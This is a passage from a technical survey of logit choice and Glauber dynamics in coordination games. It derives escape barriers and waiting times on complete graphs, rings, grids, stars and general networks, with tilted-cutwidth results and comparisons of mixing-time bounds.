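Physicists know the Ising model on the complete graph as the Curie–Weiss model. Write m = 2x − 1 for the magnetisation, which runs from −1 at all-B to +1 at all-A. The rest-point equation becomes

m = tanh(b(m + h)), with b = β(2 + α)/4 and h = α/(2 + α).

Here b is the inverse temperature in physicists' units and h is the external field, which is 1/3 when α = 1. With no field, the critical b is 1, which corresponds to β = 2 in the first row of the threshold table.

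*Metastability for Glauber Dynamics on the Complete Graph with Coupling Disorder* (Bovier, den Hollander and Marello, 2021) studies a model in which each agent i has a random weight J(i), and agents i and j interact with strength proportional to J(i)J(j). For large n, the system is metastable only if b is above one over the mean of J² and h is below a critical value that depends on b. If the average weight is fixed, more inequality between agents raises the mean of J², so metastability can persist at higher noise.

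They also give the mean crossover time, including the factor in front of the exponential, with a relative error that vanishes as n grows. The exponent is n times a difference in free energy, which is energy minus entropy/b. This is the same correction as in G. When the weights are random, the exponent also has a random part of order √n, so the escape times of two large populations with weights drawn from the same distribution can differ by a factor exponential in √n. The waiting time divided by its mean still approaches an exponential distribution.

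Unequal weights can also produce more than two metastable states. And the critical field doesn't always rise as the noise falls, so lowering the noise can end metastability, and lowering it further can bring it back.

### Does the order of limits matter?

There are two ways to study a large population at low noise. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, take the noise to zero first and then let the population grow. They show that (η/n) · ln E[T] tends to the smallest total payoff loss along any continuous path out of the equilibrium. With two actions there is only one path to consider, and its total loss is the area of the triangle, 1/(2(2 + α)).

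Taking the population to infinity first gives G, which is close to β/(2(2 + α)) minus a constant. As the noise then falls, ηG tends to 1/(2(2 + α)), the same limit as in the other order. The order also makes no difference in Sandholm's result for the long-run distribution, which holds even if both limits are taken at once. The entropy term in the logarithm of π_z has a factor of η that the payoff term doesn't, so it vanishes whichever limit comes first.

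ηG converges slowly to its small-noise limit as β grows. For α = 1 the limit is 0.167, but ηG is only 0.021 at β = 4, 0.104 at β = 10 and 0.160 at β = 100. The limit also misses the threshold at η ≈ 0.32, because η always ends up below it on the way to zero. The fixed-noise calculation is therefore the right one for a real population with a given error rate. The small-noise limit shows which equilibrium is selected and how barriers compare, but its estimate of the escape time can be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

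### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the state is no longer a single number, and there are many paths out of an equilibrium. Suppose everyone plays B, where a match has a payoff of 1. Matches on two other actions, A and C, have payoffs of 2 and 3, and mismatches have a payoff of 0. If everyone who errs picks A, the barrier is n/6, as before. If everyone who errs picks C, only a quarter of the population has to switch, and the barrier is n/8. If errors split evenly between A and C, 40% have to switch before C becomes the best reply, and the barrier is 0.22n. The mixed path has a higher barrier than either pure path because an agent who switches to C raises the payoff from playing C but not the payoff from playing A.

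Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2021), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, prove that this holds much more generally. They assume some regularity conditions and the marginal bandwagon property, which means that when someone switches to an action, the agents already playing it benefit most. Under logit choice in the large-population limit, the most likely escape from a convention is then the same mistake repeated. They show this by rearranging any path into a more likely one, in which agents leave the old convention before anyone leaves another action, and switches to the same action come one after another. In small populations, the most likely path can combine two kinds of mistake.

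For any number of actions, this reduces a search over all paths to a comparison of one route per alternative action. Sandholm and Staudigl solve the path problem directly with optimal control theory, but only for a class of three-action games. They reach the same conclusion about leaving an equilibrium. The most likely route from one equilibrium to a particular other one can be more complicated. If the game has no potential, it may first lead towards the third action, then turn and pass through a state where all three are in use.

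At fixed noise, a third action also removes the guarantee that more noise helps. With two actions, agents who choose at random split evenly, so a small advantage is enough to give A a majority. With m actions, random choice gives each action only 1/m of the agents. Ellison and colleagues show that the best action then gains a majority quickly only if noise is neither too low nor too high. With three actions, two of which have a payoff of 1 for a match, their condition guarantees that some noise level works if the best action's payoff is more than about 2.65. If the payoffs of three or more actions are too close together, no noise level works.

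## Rings and grids: how a small cluster spreads

In a well-mixed population, switching to A lowers an agent's payoff until a fixed share of the population has switched. If agents interact only with a few neighbours, a handful of A-players can make A the best reply for the agents next to them, so the barrier to A's spread does not grow with the population.

With summed payoffs, we can find the barrier by counting links. Compared with all-B, each A–A link adds α to the potential Φ and each A–B link takes away 1:

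Φ − Φ(all-B) = α × (number of A–A links) − (number of A–B links).

### The barrier on a ring

A row of k adjacent A-players on a ring has k − 1 links inside it and two links to B-players, so Φ has changed by α(k − 1) − 2. The first switch lowers Φ by 2, and each further switch raises it by α. Φ is therefore lowest right after the first switch, and the barrier is 2 on a ring of any size, for any α above 0. Φ returns to its starting level once 1 + 2/α agents play A.

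Moving from all-A back to all-B is much harder, because a row of B-players in an all-A ring loses another α each time it grows, until only one A-player is left. The barrier for leaving all-A is therefore 2 + αn, or 102 on a ring of 100 agents with α = 1.

More neighbours raise the barrier out of all-B, but the length of the ring still doesn't matter. If each agent is linked to the five nearest on either side and α = 1, the first agent to switch loses 10, the next three lose 7, 4 and 1, and everyone after that gains. The losses add up to 22, the same as the barrier in a well-mixed population of eleven.

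### Waiting for a pair that lasts

Suppose again that each agent has two neighbours. An agent whose neighbours both play B picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(2β)). At low noise, the probability that a neighbour of this lone A-player switches to A before the lone player returns to B is 2/3, as in the ring of six. The mean wait for a pair of adjacent A-players is therefore about (3/2)exp(2β) revisions.

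A pair isn't completely safe, because the agents at its ends sometimes err. The length of the row does a random walk that drifts upwards. If each agent revises once per unit of time on average, each end of the row advances at an average speed of

v = tanh(αβ/2).

Solving the random walk shows that a lone A-player starts a row that never dies out with probability 2v/(1 + 2v). This probability tends to 2/3 as the noise falls. If α is close to zero, so is v, and almost every row dies out.

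For α = 1 and β = 4 (η = 0.25), v is 0.96 and the probability is 0.66. Since p is 1/2,982, the first lasting row takes about 4,500 revisions to appear. That number is the same for every ring size, because any agent can start the row. Revisions per agent therefore fall from 45 in a ring of 100 agents to 4.5 in a ring of 1,000.

### Many rows at once

A single row would need more than 500 revisions per agent to get round a ring of 1,000. It doesn't have to, since other rows start in the meantime and meet it. Let s be the rate at which each agent starts lasting rows, here 0.66/2,982. An agent is still playing B at time t only if no row began near enough to have reached it. That has probability exp(−svt²), so half the ring plays A when

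t = √(ln 2/(sv)),

which is about 57 revisions per agent. The formula applies to any ring much longer than 100 agents, including one with a million. The square root also halves the exponent, so on a long ring the wait grows like exp(β), although the barrier is 2.

To compare the ring with the well-mixed population of the previous section, we have to average payoffs in both. The well-mixed population of 100 agents, with α = 1 and β = 4, took about 81,000 revisions per agent to reach a majority for A. On a ring of 100 agents with the same noise, the first mistake lowers the agent's payoff by only 1, and half the agents play A after about nine revisions each.

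The first pair can also come from variation in the starting choices instead of noise. Blume points out that when interaction is local, this variation can replace the persistent randomness that a well-mixed population needs.

### Ellison's comparison

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, was the first to use this contrast to ask when long-run predictions are useful. The players sit on a circle and play against their k nearest neighbours on each side. In every period, each player errs with a fixed probability ε and otherwise chooses a best reply to the previous period's play. Ellison compares this with uniform matching, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

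Weidenholzer compares the circle with uniform matching in a version where agents don't all revise at once. On a circle where each agent has k neighbours on each side, k adjacent A-players are enough for A to spread to everyone. Half the neighbours of the agent next to them play A, so that agent switches, and then the next one does too. The expected wait for all-A is of order 1/εᵏ, whatever the population size. Under uniform matching, 101 agents with a threshold of 2/5 (α = 1/2) need 40 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10⁵² periods if each agent errs in 1% of periods. On a circle with one neighbour on each side, a single mistake can be enough, and at the same error rate about one agent errs in every period.

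All-A is also hard to leave on the circle, because any k + 1 adjacent A-players keep playing A, and A spreads from them back to the other agents. Leaving all-A therefore takes at least one mistake in every group of k + 1 adjacent agents, or about 50 mistakes for the 101 agents.

Ellison's proof that the wait stays bounded uses a coupling, which means running two processes on the same random draws. In the first process, everyone outside a small stretch of the circle plays B forever. Even in this worst case, the whole stretch will very probably be playing A after some time T. In the second, which is the real process, some outsiders will play A, and this can only make A more likely inside the stretch. Every agent belongs to such a stretch, so each agent will very probably be playing A after the same time T, whatever the size of the circle.

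The argument shows that a bound exists but gives no convenient number. Ellison and colleagues later found one for a circle in which each agent has two neighbours and agents revise one at a time. They used a weighted sum of the share of agents playing A and the share whose best reply is A, which always rises on average until A has taken over. From any start, the expected time until a share 1 − 4ε of the agents have A as their best reply is therefore at most 2/ε² revisions per agent. The sum needs both shares because the share playing A stays constant on average in the alternating pattern ABAB, and the share whose best reply is A does so in other patterns, such as BABBAB repeated.

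This bound is valid but very loose. At ε = 0.01 it allows 20,000 revisions per agent, while the argument with many rows gives roughly 20 starting from all-B.

Ellison concluded that historical factors largely determine play in a large population with uniform matching, and that it is more reasonable to expect evolutionary forces to decide the outcome when players interact with small sets of neighbours. The reasoning about uniform matching is sound when errors are rare and have a fixed probability, but a well-mixed population also escapes quickly when logit noise is above the critical level.

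### Close-knit groups

A ring is an unusually simple network. Young (2000), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, extended the result to logit choice on any network made up of small groups whose members interact mostly with each other.

Morris's cohesion, which is measured for each member separately, is too weak for this. Young calls a group r-close-knit if, for every subset of its members, the number of links from the subset to the group is at least r times the subset's total degree, counting each link between two members of the subset once. In a two-by-two block on a square grid, each agent has half its neighbours inside the block, so the block is 1/2-cohesive. But the block has only four internal links and a total degree of 16, so it is only 1/4-close-knit.

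The condition has to cover every subset because a group can start reverting to B at its weakest part. Young draws a cluster of A-players on a grid where α = 1/2. The whole cluster has a ratio of 0.4125, above the threshold of 1/(2 + α) = 0.4, but four agents in a bent tail have a ratio of only 0.375, so Φ rises if those four switch back to B.

A family of networks is close-knit if, for every r below 1/2, there is a group size k such that each agent in each network belongs to an r-close-knit group of at most k members. Rings and square grids both qualify. In a grid, a square of side h is (1/2 − 1/(2h))-close-knit. Young proves that, for such a family and a high enough β, the time until almost everyone plays A with high probability has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of agents or their initial actions.

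The proof combines Ellison's coupling argument with the potential Φ. It takes an r-close-knit group, with r above the threshold, and holds everyone outside it at B. By the condition on subsets, the profile in which the whole group plays A has a higher Φ than any other profile the group can reach. The group's Gibbs distribution therefore puts nearly all its weight on that profile when noise is low. A group of at most k agents can be connected in only finitely many ways, so a single waiting time works for all such groups. Letting the outsiders revise their actions can only speed up the group's move to A.

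The bound does not depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with β, and the proof is not designed to make it tight. On a grid with α = 1/2, the proof needs squares of side 6, or 36 agents, because a square of side 5 reaches the threshold without exceeding it. A square of side 6 can keep its action indefinitely even if every agent outside it plays the other one. A smaller cluster can still take over, because it only has to be more likely to grow than to shrink, and seven agents are enough for that on this grid.

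### The critical cluster on a grid

If α is between 0 and 2, an agent on a square grid needs two A-neighbours before A is its best reply. Montanari and Saberi describe how, without noise, A fills at most the smallest rectangle around the first A-players and stops. A single mistake beside the rectangle can then cause a whole new row to switch to A.

Suppose the side that grows is ℓ agents long. The first agent to switch has one A-neighbour and three B-neighbours, so it loses 2 − α. The next one along has two of each and gains 2α, as do all the others. Adding the side costs

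2 − α − 2α(ℓ − 1) = 2 − α(2ℓ − 1).

Adding a side of length ℓ to the cluster produces a net gain when ℓ is above 1/α + 1/2 and a net loss when it is below. For α = 1/4 the threshold is 4.5, so a new side of four produces a net loss of 1/4 and a new side of five produces a net gain of 1/4.

The table shows how far Φ is below its value at all-B as a cluster grows from nothing, one side at a time, with α = 1/4.

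| rectangle of A-players | drop in Φ at the rectangle | largest drop while adding the next side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 10.75 |
| 3 × 4 | 9.75 | 11.5 |
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 11.75 |
| 4 × 5 | 10.25 | 12 |
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 11.75 |
| 5 × 6 | 9.75 | 11.5 |

The first switch to A lowers the potential by 4, but the full barrier is 12. The process reaches the top of the barrier with 21 A-players, arranged in a four-by-five rectangle with one more agent next to a long side.

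Every other route requires at least as large a drop in Φ. Each path passes through some profile with exactly 21 A-players. If they occupy r rows and c columns, then rc is at least 21, so r + c is at least 10. On a wrapped grid at least ten agents wide, if no row or column is filled with A-players, each occupied row and column contributes at least two A–B links, for a total of at least 20. If a row or column is filled, there are still at least 20. The 21 agents have 84 link-ends, which leaves at most 32 A–A links, so the drop in Φ is at least 20 − 32/4 = 12.

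The same calculation works for other values of α. When 1/α is a whole number, the critical cluster has 1/α² + 1/α + 1 agents and the barrier is exactly 4 + 2/α.

| α | agents in the critical cluster | barrier | side of the square at which Φ is back to its all-B value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 111 | 24 | 21 |

The size of A's advantage therefore matters far more on a grid than on a ring. Reducing α from 1 to 1/10 leaves the ring's barrier at 2 but raises the grid's from 6 to 24. At β = 2, that multiplies the wait on a grid of given size by a factor of the order of e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

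### Erosion against growth

In *Critical Droplets and Metastability for a Glauber Dynamics at Very Low Temperatures*, Neves and Schonmann (1991) derive the same critical cluster for the Ising model on a wrapped square grid with a small external field h. The critical droplet is a square whose side L is the smallest whole number above 2/h, and the barrier is 4L − h(L² − L + 1). The standard game corresponds to h = 4α/(2 + α), with every energy multiplied by 1 + α/2. For α = 1/4, h is 4/9, L is 5, and the barrier is 10.67 in their units, or 12 in the game's units.

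They explain the spread by comparing how a cluster shrinks with how it grows. A cluster shrinks from its corners. A corner agent has two A-neighbours and loses 2α by switching to B. Removing a whole side of ℓ agents takes ℓ − 1 such losses, after which the last agent gains by switching. The cluster grows when an agent beside it switches to A by mistake, losing 2 − α. With α = 1/4, removing a side of four takes a total loss of 1.5, less than the 1.75 needed for growth, so the cluster shrinks. Removing a side of five takes a total loss of 2, so the cluster grows.

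Neves and Schonmann prove that, as the noise vanishes, whether a rectangle spreads or disappears depends only on the length of its shorter side. At α = 1/4, a four-by-fifty strip almost certainly disappears, while a five-by-five square almost certainly takes over the grid.

A cluster's first moves can be a misleading guide to whether it will spread. When α is below 2/3, a single mistake at a corner of the cluster loses less payoff than a mistake beside it, so even a cluster that will eventually spread loses agents on average at first. Most of these agents switch back before the cluster erodes further. Neves and Schonmann use this to criticise an earlier, non-rigorous study that judged clusters by whether they grow at the start.

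They also prove that the process passes through the critical droplet before escaping with probability tending to one, and that the escape time divided by its mean converges to an exponential distribution. Their paper uses the Metropolis rule, but Neves and Schonmann (1992), in *Behavior of Droplets for a Class of Glauber Dynamics at Very Low-Temperature*, extend the droplet results to every rule, including the logit rule, in which the rate of a flip depends only on its energy cost and never rises with that cost.

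Jacquier notes that the barrier is lower if the grid doesn't wrap round. With summed payoffs, an agent in a corner who switches first loses payoff on only two links, and a cluster growing out of the corner has only two sides exposed. For α = 1/4, the critical cluster in a corner has seven agents and the barrier is 4, a third of the barrier in the interior. A grid has four corners however large it is, so escape starting from a corner doesn't get faster as agents are added.

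### Large grids

In the interior, Bovier and Manzo's formula implies fewer revisions per agent on a larger grid. In *Homogeneous Nucleation for Glauber and Kawasaki Dynamics in Large Volumes*, Bovier, den Hollander and Spitoni (2010) let the grid grow as the noise vanishes and find that the number of revisions per agent before the first critical droplet forms is inversely proportional to the number of agents.

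On a very large grid, the first cluster is too far away to matter to most agents, and the wait depends on how often clusters start and how fast they spread. For α = 1/4, clusters start at a rate of order exp(−12β) per agent. A long side of a cluster advances when a mistake with a payoff loss of 1.75 starts a new row, which then fills in both directions. As on the ring, the speed scales as the square root of the rate of such mistakes, so it is of order exp(−0.875β). A cluster reaches a given agent by time t if it started within a distance of about t times that speed. The number of such clusters is of order t³ · exp(−12β) · exp(−1.75β), which reaches one when t is about exp(4.6β).

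With unlimited agents, the exponent falls from 12 to about 4.6. Cerf and Manzo (2012), in *Nucleation and growth for the Ising model in d dimensions*, prove a law of this kind for infinite grids in three or more dimensions, extending Dehghanpour and Schonmann's work in two dimensions. Under a small positive field, the time until the favoured phase reaches a given site is still finite and grows like exp(κβ), where κ depends on the dimension and the field.

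### When neither action has an advantage

All of this requires α > 0. If α = 0, A–A links add nothing to Φ, and the drop in Φ equals the number of A–B links. Each new side added to a rectangle then lowers Φ by 2, whatever its length, so there is no critical cluster beyond which growth raises Φ.

The number of A–B links keeps rising until the A-players reach all the way round the grid. On a wrapped grid of n agents, any profile with half the agents playing A has at least 2√n A–B links. Filling the grid row by row never creates more than 2√n + 2, so the barrier is between 2√n and 2√n + 2. With 10,000 agents it is at least 200, compared with 12 when α = 1/4. In d dimensions, the boundary around half the population grows as n to the power (d − 1)/d, and so does the barrier. A three-dimensional grid of a million agents has a barrier of about 20,000.

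Montanari and Saberi observe that without a bias, their measure of the barrier becomes the cutwidth of the network. As agents switch one after another, the number of links between those who have switched and those who haven't rises to some maximum, and the cutwidth is the smallest maximum that any order of switching can achieve. They show that with any fixed bias, the barrier stays bounded on every d-dimensional network with short links. But the smaller the bias, the larger the network must be before the barrier stops growing. On a square grid, this happens only when the grid is about 2/α agents wide, so with α = 1/100, the barrier is still growing at 100 by 100.

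In one dimension the power (d − 1)/d is zero, and the ring's barrier is 2 with or without a bias. But when α = 0, a longer ring no longer escapes sooner. An agent at the edge of a row is indifferent, so the row is as likely to shrink as to grow, and a lone A-player converts the whole ring with a probability of only about 1/n. Making the ring ten times as long gives ten times as many places to start but cuts the chance of success at each to about a tenth, so the two effects roughly cancel.

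## A formula for the barrier on any network

For the ring and the grid, we found an order for agents to switch to A that keeps the drop in potential small, then checked that no other route out of all-B has a smaller drop. Montanari and Saberi turned these two steps into a formula for any network with summed payoffs.

### Cut minus bias

Let S be the set of agents who play A. The cut of S is the number of links between S and everyone else, which is the number of A–B links. The degrees of the agents in S add up to the cut plus twice the number of A–A links. Substituting this into the formula for Φ from the previous section gives

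Φ(all-B) − Φ(S) = (1 + α/2) × [cut(S) − h × (total degree of S)], with h = α/(2 + α).

The bias of S is h times its total degree, where h is the external field from the Curie–Weiss model and measures A's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. As A spreads, the cut lowers the potential and the bias raises it.

Now put the agents in some order, switch them to A one at a time, and record the largest value of cut minus bias along the way. The tilted cutwidth is the smallest such maximum that any order can achieve:

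Γ(G) = min over orders { max over t of [cut(Sₜ) − bias(Sₜ)] },

where Sₜ contains the first t agents. Without the bias, this is the ordinary cutwidth. Multiplying by 1 + α/2 converts it into a drop in Φ.

On a ring, switching agents in a row keeps the cut at 2 while the bias grows, so the cut minus the bias is largest right after the first switch, at 2 − 2h. This converts to a barrier of 2. On the complete graph, the order of switching doesn't matter. After t switches the cut is t(n − t) and the bias is h(n − 1)t, so for large n the maximum difference is about (1 − h)²n²/4, which converts to a barrier of n²/(2(2 + α)). Both barriers match the earlier results.

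### A checkpoint that every path must pass

Any particular order gives only an upper bound on the barrier, since a better one may exist. For a lower bound, take a family Ω of profiles that contains all-B but not all-A, and that no path can leave by switching agents from A to B. Every path from all-B to all-A must then leave Ω when an agent switches from B to A. For each possible exit, take the larger of the values of cut minus bias just before and just after the switch. The smallest of these numbers over all exits is a lower bound on the barrier.

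The tilted cut is the best lower bound that any such family gives. The argument for the grid with α = 1/4 used one such family, the profiles with at most 20 A-players.

### The slowest part of the network

Montanari and Saberi prove that the typical time to reach all-A, from the worst starting profile, is

exp(2βΓ\* + o(β)).

Here o(β) is any term that grows more slowly than β as the noise vanishes. Their β equals β(2 + α)/4 in the notation used so far, so the barrier in payoff units is (1 + α/2)Γ\*.

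Γ\* equals both the largest tilted cutwidth and the largest tilted cut of any subgraph, where a subgraph is a group of agents and the links among them. Everyone outside the group plays A, which adds 1 to a member's bias for each link to an outsider.

Subgraphs matter because the process can stop at an intermediate equilibrium and face a larger barrier there than at the start. For example, suppose α = 1 and the network has a ring of 100 agents and a team of ten agents who are all linked to each other. One team member is also linked to one agent on the ring. From all-B, A can start on the ring at a loss of 2 and then spread round it, raising Φ by 99 overall. The team still plays B. If the member with the outside link switches first, it loses 7. The next two to switch lose 6 and 3, the fourth is indifferent, and the rest gain, so the team's barrier is 16.

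Φ never falls more than 2 below its all-B value along this path, so the tilted cutwidth of the full network gives a barrier of only 2. The team's own tilted cutwidth gives the correct barrier of 16. After three switches, the team's cut is 21 and its bias is 31/3, and (3/2) × (21 − 31/3) = 16.

At β = 2, the wait for the team is longer than the wait for the ring by a factor of order e²⁸, or about 10¹². The theorem gives the longer wait because it concerns the time until everybody plays A. For the time until 90% of the population has adopted A, the relevant exponent is 2. Montanari and Saberi acknowledge that in practice nobody may observe the last few agents, and they show that most of their results for particular families of networks also hold for the time until a large share has switched.

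### Why the best path only adds adopters

The proof begins with the energy-barrier law for reversible chains, which takes a minimum over all paths. These include paths on which agents switch to A, back to B and to A again, so there are far more of them than there are orders. To rule them out, Montanari and Saberi use the fact that an agent gains more from switching to A when more of the others already play it. In mathematical terms, −Φ is submodular. For any two sets S and T of A-players,

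Φ(S ∪ T) + Φ(S ∩ T) = Φ(S) + Φ(T) + (2 + α) × L,

where L is the number of links between agents who are only in S and agents who are only in T. Those links are A–A in the union and B–B in the intersection, but A–B in both S and T.

Montanari and Saberi allow any number of agents to return to B in a single step, and they show that this extra freedom doesn't make escape easier. Let S₀ be the set of A-players in the worst starting profile. Sending some of them back to B can't raise Φ. If it did, the process could jump to a profile with higher Φ and continue from there, so that profile would have an even larger barrier and S₀ wouldn't be the worst start.

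We can change any path from S₀ to all-A so that the agents in S₀ play A throughout. By the identity above, this never lowers Φ, because the intersection of S₀ with any other set has potential no higher than S₀ does. The original A-players therefore have no reason to switch.

Next, suppose that a group of agents switches to A partway along a path and later switches back. Montanari and Saberi show that we can always improve such a path. If part of the group was never worth adding, leaving those agents out keeps Φ at least as high at every stage. Otherwise the group is worth keeping, and it becomes more valuable as A spreads. The proof takes some care because members join at different times, and some may be worth adding even if the whole group isn't.

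So some best path never sends anyone back to B. Montanari and Saberi take this as evidence that A spreads the way we expect a new behaviour to spread. Actual runs need not follow such a path, though, since agents can switch back and forth without taking Φ below its value at the saddle.

For any subgraph, the tilted cut is at most the tilted cutwidth, because every order of switching agents to A must eventually leave Ω. The two are equal for the slowest subgraph but can differ for others. The proof of equality uses the slowest-decaying mode of the process before it reaches its target. This mode assigns each profile a weight that never rises when an agent switches to A. The profiles with weights above a suitable level therefore form a family Ω, and the lowest exit from Ω is as high as the barrier.

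### A star with thirty leaves

A star is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the hub has m leaves and j of them switch to A first. Each loses 1, because its only neighbour plays B. The hub then gains (2 + α)j − m by switching, and each remaining leaf gains 1 + α. The largest drop in Φ is therefore j or m − (1 + α)j, whichever is greater. The two are equal when j = m/(2 + α), so apart from rounding the barrier is

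Γ(all-B) ≈ m/(2 + α).

For m = 30 and α = 1, ten leaves switch first, and Φ falls from 30 to 20. The barrier is this initial drop of 10. The hub is then indifferent, and once it has switched, each of the other 20 leaves raises Φ by 2 when it switches, bringing Φ to 60. In Montanari and Saberi's units, cut minus bias is 10 − 10/3 just before the hub switches and 20 − 40/3 just after. Both equal 20/3, which converts to 10 in units of Φ.

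To check that no path requires a smaller drop in Φ, let Ω be the set of profiles in which the hub plays B and at most nine leaves play A. If a path leaves Ω because a tenth leaf switches to A, Φ has dropped by 10. If it leaves because the hub switches to A when j ≤ 9 leaves play A, Φ has dropped by 30 − 2j, which is at least 12.

The way back from all-A to all-B crosses the same saddle, so its barrier is 60 − 20 = 40, or (1 + α)²m/(2 + α) in general. The two barriers differ by 30, the difference in Φ between all-A and all-B.

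A ring of 30 agents also has 30 links, but its barrier is 2. The star is harder to convert because the hub can lose a large payoff when payoffs are summed over its links. With averaged payoffs, the star's barrier would be 1, as it was for the star with six leaves.

The star also shows how much the o(β) term can matter. At β = 2, exp(10β) is about 485 million, but the process takes a little over 30,000 revisions on average to get from all-B to all-A, mainly because there are about 30 million ways to choose the ten leaves that switch first. Montanari and Saberi warn that the o(β) term can contain factors that depend on n, even when Γ\* stays bounded.

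### Expansion

Whether the barrier grows with the network depends largely on how the cut grows with the size of a group. A network is an expander if every group of up to half the agents has outside links in proportion to its size. Montanari and Saberi prove a lemma that relates expansion to the barrier in both directions.

For the upper bound, suppose that every subgraph has a set of any size k whose cut is at most a·k^γ, for fixed a and γ with γ below 1. Then Γ\* stays below a constant that depends on a, γ, h and the highest degree, but not on the number of agents. This is because the bias grows in proportion to k, so it eventually exceeds the cut.

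On the square grid, a square of side s has a cut of 4s and a bias of 4hs². Cut minus bias is largest at s = 1/(2h), where it equals 1/h. For α = 1/4, the side is 4.5 and Φ drops by about 10.1. The exact barrier is higher, at 12, because the square has to grow one agent at a time.

In the proof, A spreads block by block. In Morris's model of contagion without noise, A spreads if the agents can switch in an order such that A is each agent's best reply when its turn comes. Montanari and Saberi replace single agents with blocks of bounded size. Converting a block may require losing some potential, but these losses don't accumulate from one block to the next.

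The lemma's main application is the earlier result that any fixed bias keeps the barrier bounded on finite-range d-dimensional networks. In such a network, every agent has a position in d-dimensional space, no link is longer than some fixed distance, and a given volume can hold only a limited number of agents. The cut of a compact group of k agents then grows no faster than k to the power (d − 1)/d. The condition is hard to verify because it must hold for every subgraph, and removing agents can leave oddly shaped groups. But the remaining agents keep their positions and short links. Montanari and Saberi divide the space into cubes, pick the cube with the largest bias, and show that it or a slightly larger region around it has a small enough cut.

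The proof gives a bound of order (1/h)^(d−1) · ln(1/h). On the square grid the exact barrier is 4 + 2/α, or 3 + 1/h, so the bound has the right order for small h apart from the logarithm. The bound isn't meant to be numerically accurate. For the square grid with α = 1, the proof uses cubes 48 agents wide, while the actual critical cluster has three agents.

Young's result on close-knit groups also follows from the theorem. If A can spread through groups of at most k agents, Γ\* is at most k². On the grid with α = 1/2, Young's proof requires groups of 36, which gives an upper bound of 1,620 on the barrier, while the true barrier is 8.

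In the other direction, the lemma says that a single well-connected group can hold up the whole network. Let U be a group whose members each have at most M links to outsiders. Suppose every subset containing up to a share δ of U has at least λ links per member to the rest of U. If Δ is the highest degree in the network, then

Γ\* ≥ (λ − hΔ − M) × δ|U|,

with δ|U| rounded down to a whole number. To prove this, let everyone outside U play A, and let Ω contain the profiles in which fewer than δ|U| members do. Any path out of Ω reaches a set of size δ|U|, where the cut is at least λ per member and the bias at most hΔ + M per member.

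For the team of ten attached to the ring, we can take δ = 0.3, λ = 7 and M = 1. The highest degree is 10, so the lemma gives Γ\* ≥ (7 − 10/3 − 1) × 3 = 8, or a barrier of at least 12. The true barrier is 16. The bound is calculated as if every member got as much outside help as the best-connected one, so it would be exact if every member had a link to the ring.

If the whole network is an expander and λ exceeds hΔ, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of agents. Random networks and some small-world networks meet both conditions when A's advantage is small. In physics, *Estimate of the exit time for the Long Range Ising model* (2025) similarly relates the barrier on random regular graphs to the Cheeger constant, a standard measure of expansion.

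### Bounds from the ordinary cutwidth

Two groups of authors bound the speed of the process using the ordinary cutwidth χ, which leaves out the bias. Berger, Kenyon and colleagues, in *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, study the Ising model without a field, which is the game with α = 0. With β scaled as in the logit rule, they show that the relaxation time is at most

n · exp((2χ + Δ)β)

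revisions per agent. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, extend the argument to α ≥ 0 and remove Δ from the exponent. In the standard game, their bound on the mixing time is

2n³ · exp((2 + α)χβ) · [(1 + α)nβ + 1]

single revisions.

Both proofs fix a route from x to y for every pair of profiles x and y. The route goes through the agents in the order that achieves the cutwidth and changes those whose actions differ between x and y. Partway along, the early agents play as in y and the late ones as in x, so new mismatches can appear only on links between early and late agents, of which there are at most χ. The process mixes quickly if no step lies on too many routes, when each route is weighted by the long-run probabilities of its endpoints.

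The proofs bound this total by pairing the profile on the route with its mirror image, in which the early agents play as in x and the late ones as in y. In the worst case, a link between an early and a late agent is A–A in x, B–B in y, and a mismatch in both mixed profiles, so each such link contributes up to (1 + α) + 1 = 2 + α to the exponent.

At low noise, the true exponent of the mixing time is the barrier of the most stable equilibrium other than the global one. In the standard game, this barrier is (1 + α/2)Γ\*. The table compares it with the two bounds, with exponents given as multiples of β.

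| network | α | true low-noise exponent | bound of Auletta and colleagues | bound of Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ring | 1 | 2 | 6 | not covered |
| star with 30 leaves | 0 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| star with 30 leaves | 1 | 10 | 45 | not covered |
| 100 × 100 grid | 0 | about 200 | about 400 | about 404 |
| 100 × 100 grid | 1/4 | 12 | about 450 | not covered |

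Without a bias, the exponent in Auletta and colleagues' bound is twice the true exponent in these examples. For the ring with α = 0, they remove this factor of two with a separate coupling argument, which gives a mixing time of order exp(2β) · n ln n at every noise level.

With a bias, the cutwidth is the wrong measure of the barrier. On the grid, the bound grows with the grid's width, while the true barrier stays at 12. A larger α even raises the bound, although it makes escape easier. Montanari and Saberi stress this failure and note that simply adapting the method of Berger and colleagues to h > 0 doesn't fix it. The method counts the links that can become mismatched across the cut but subtracts nothing for the A–A links behind it.

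Unlike the formula for Γ\*, the cutwidth bounds hold at every noise level and state the dependence on n explicitly instead of leaving it in an o(β) term. They are most useful for networks with a small cutwidth, such as trees. Berger and colleagues show that a binary tree with about a million agents has a cutwidth below 20. The cutwidth of such a tree grows only with the logarithm of n, so at any fixed β the mixing time is bounded by a power of n, with an exponent that rises with β.

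### Computing the barrier

Γ\* is hard to calculate directly. A network of 30 agents has about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders and about a billion subgraphs. Even the ordinary cutwidth is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient method is known for networks in general. Montanari and Saberi suggest bounding Γ\* instead, as we did for the star, using a good order for the upper bound and a good family Ω for the lower bound.

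They also describe an efficient algorithm for finding an order. It repeatedly looks for sets with small cuts, using a known approximation method. If the network satisfies the conditions of their block argument, the cut at every stage is at most of the order of

bias × (ln n)² + L ln n,

where L is a constant that depends on the blocks. This is a weak guarantee for large networks. A set's cut can never exceed its total degree, which is 1/h times its bias. Once (ln n)² is well above 1/h, every order satisfies the guarantee, including very bad ones.

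## Random graphs, small worlds and hubs

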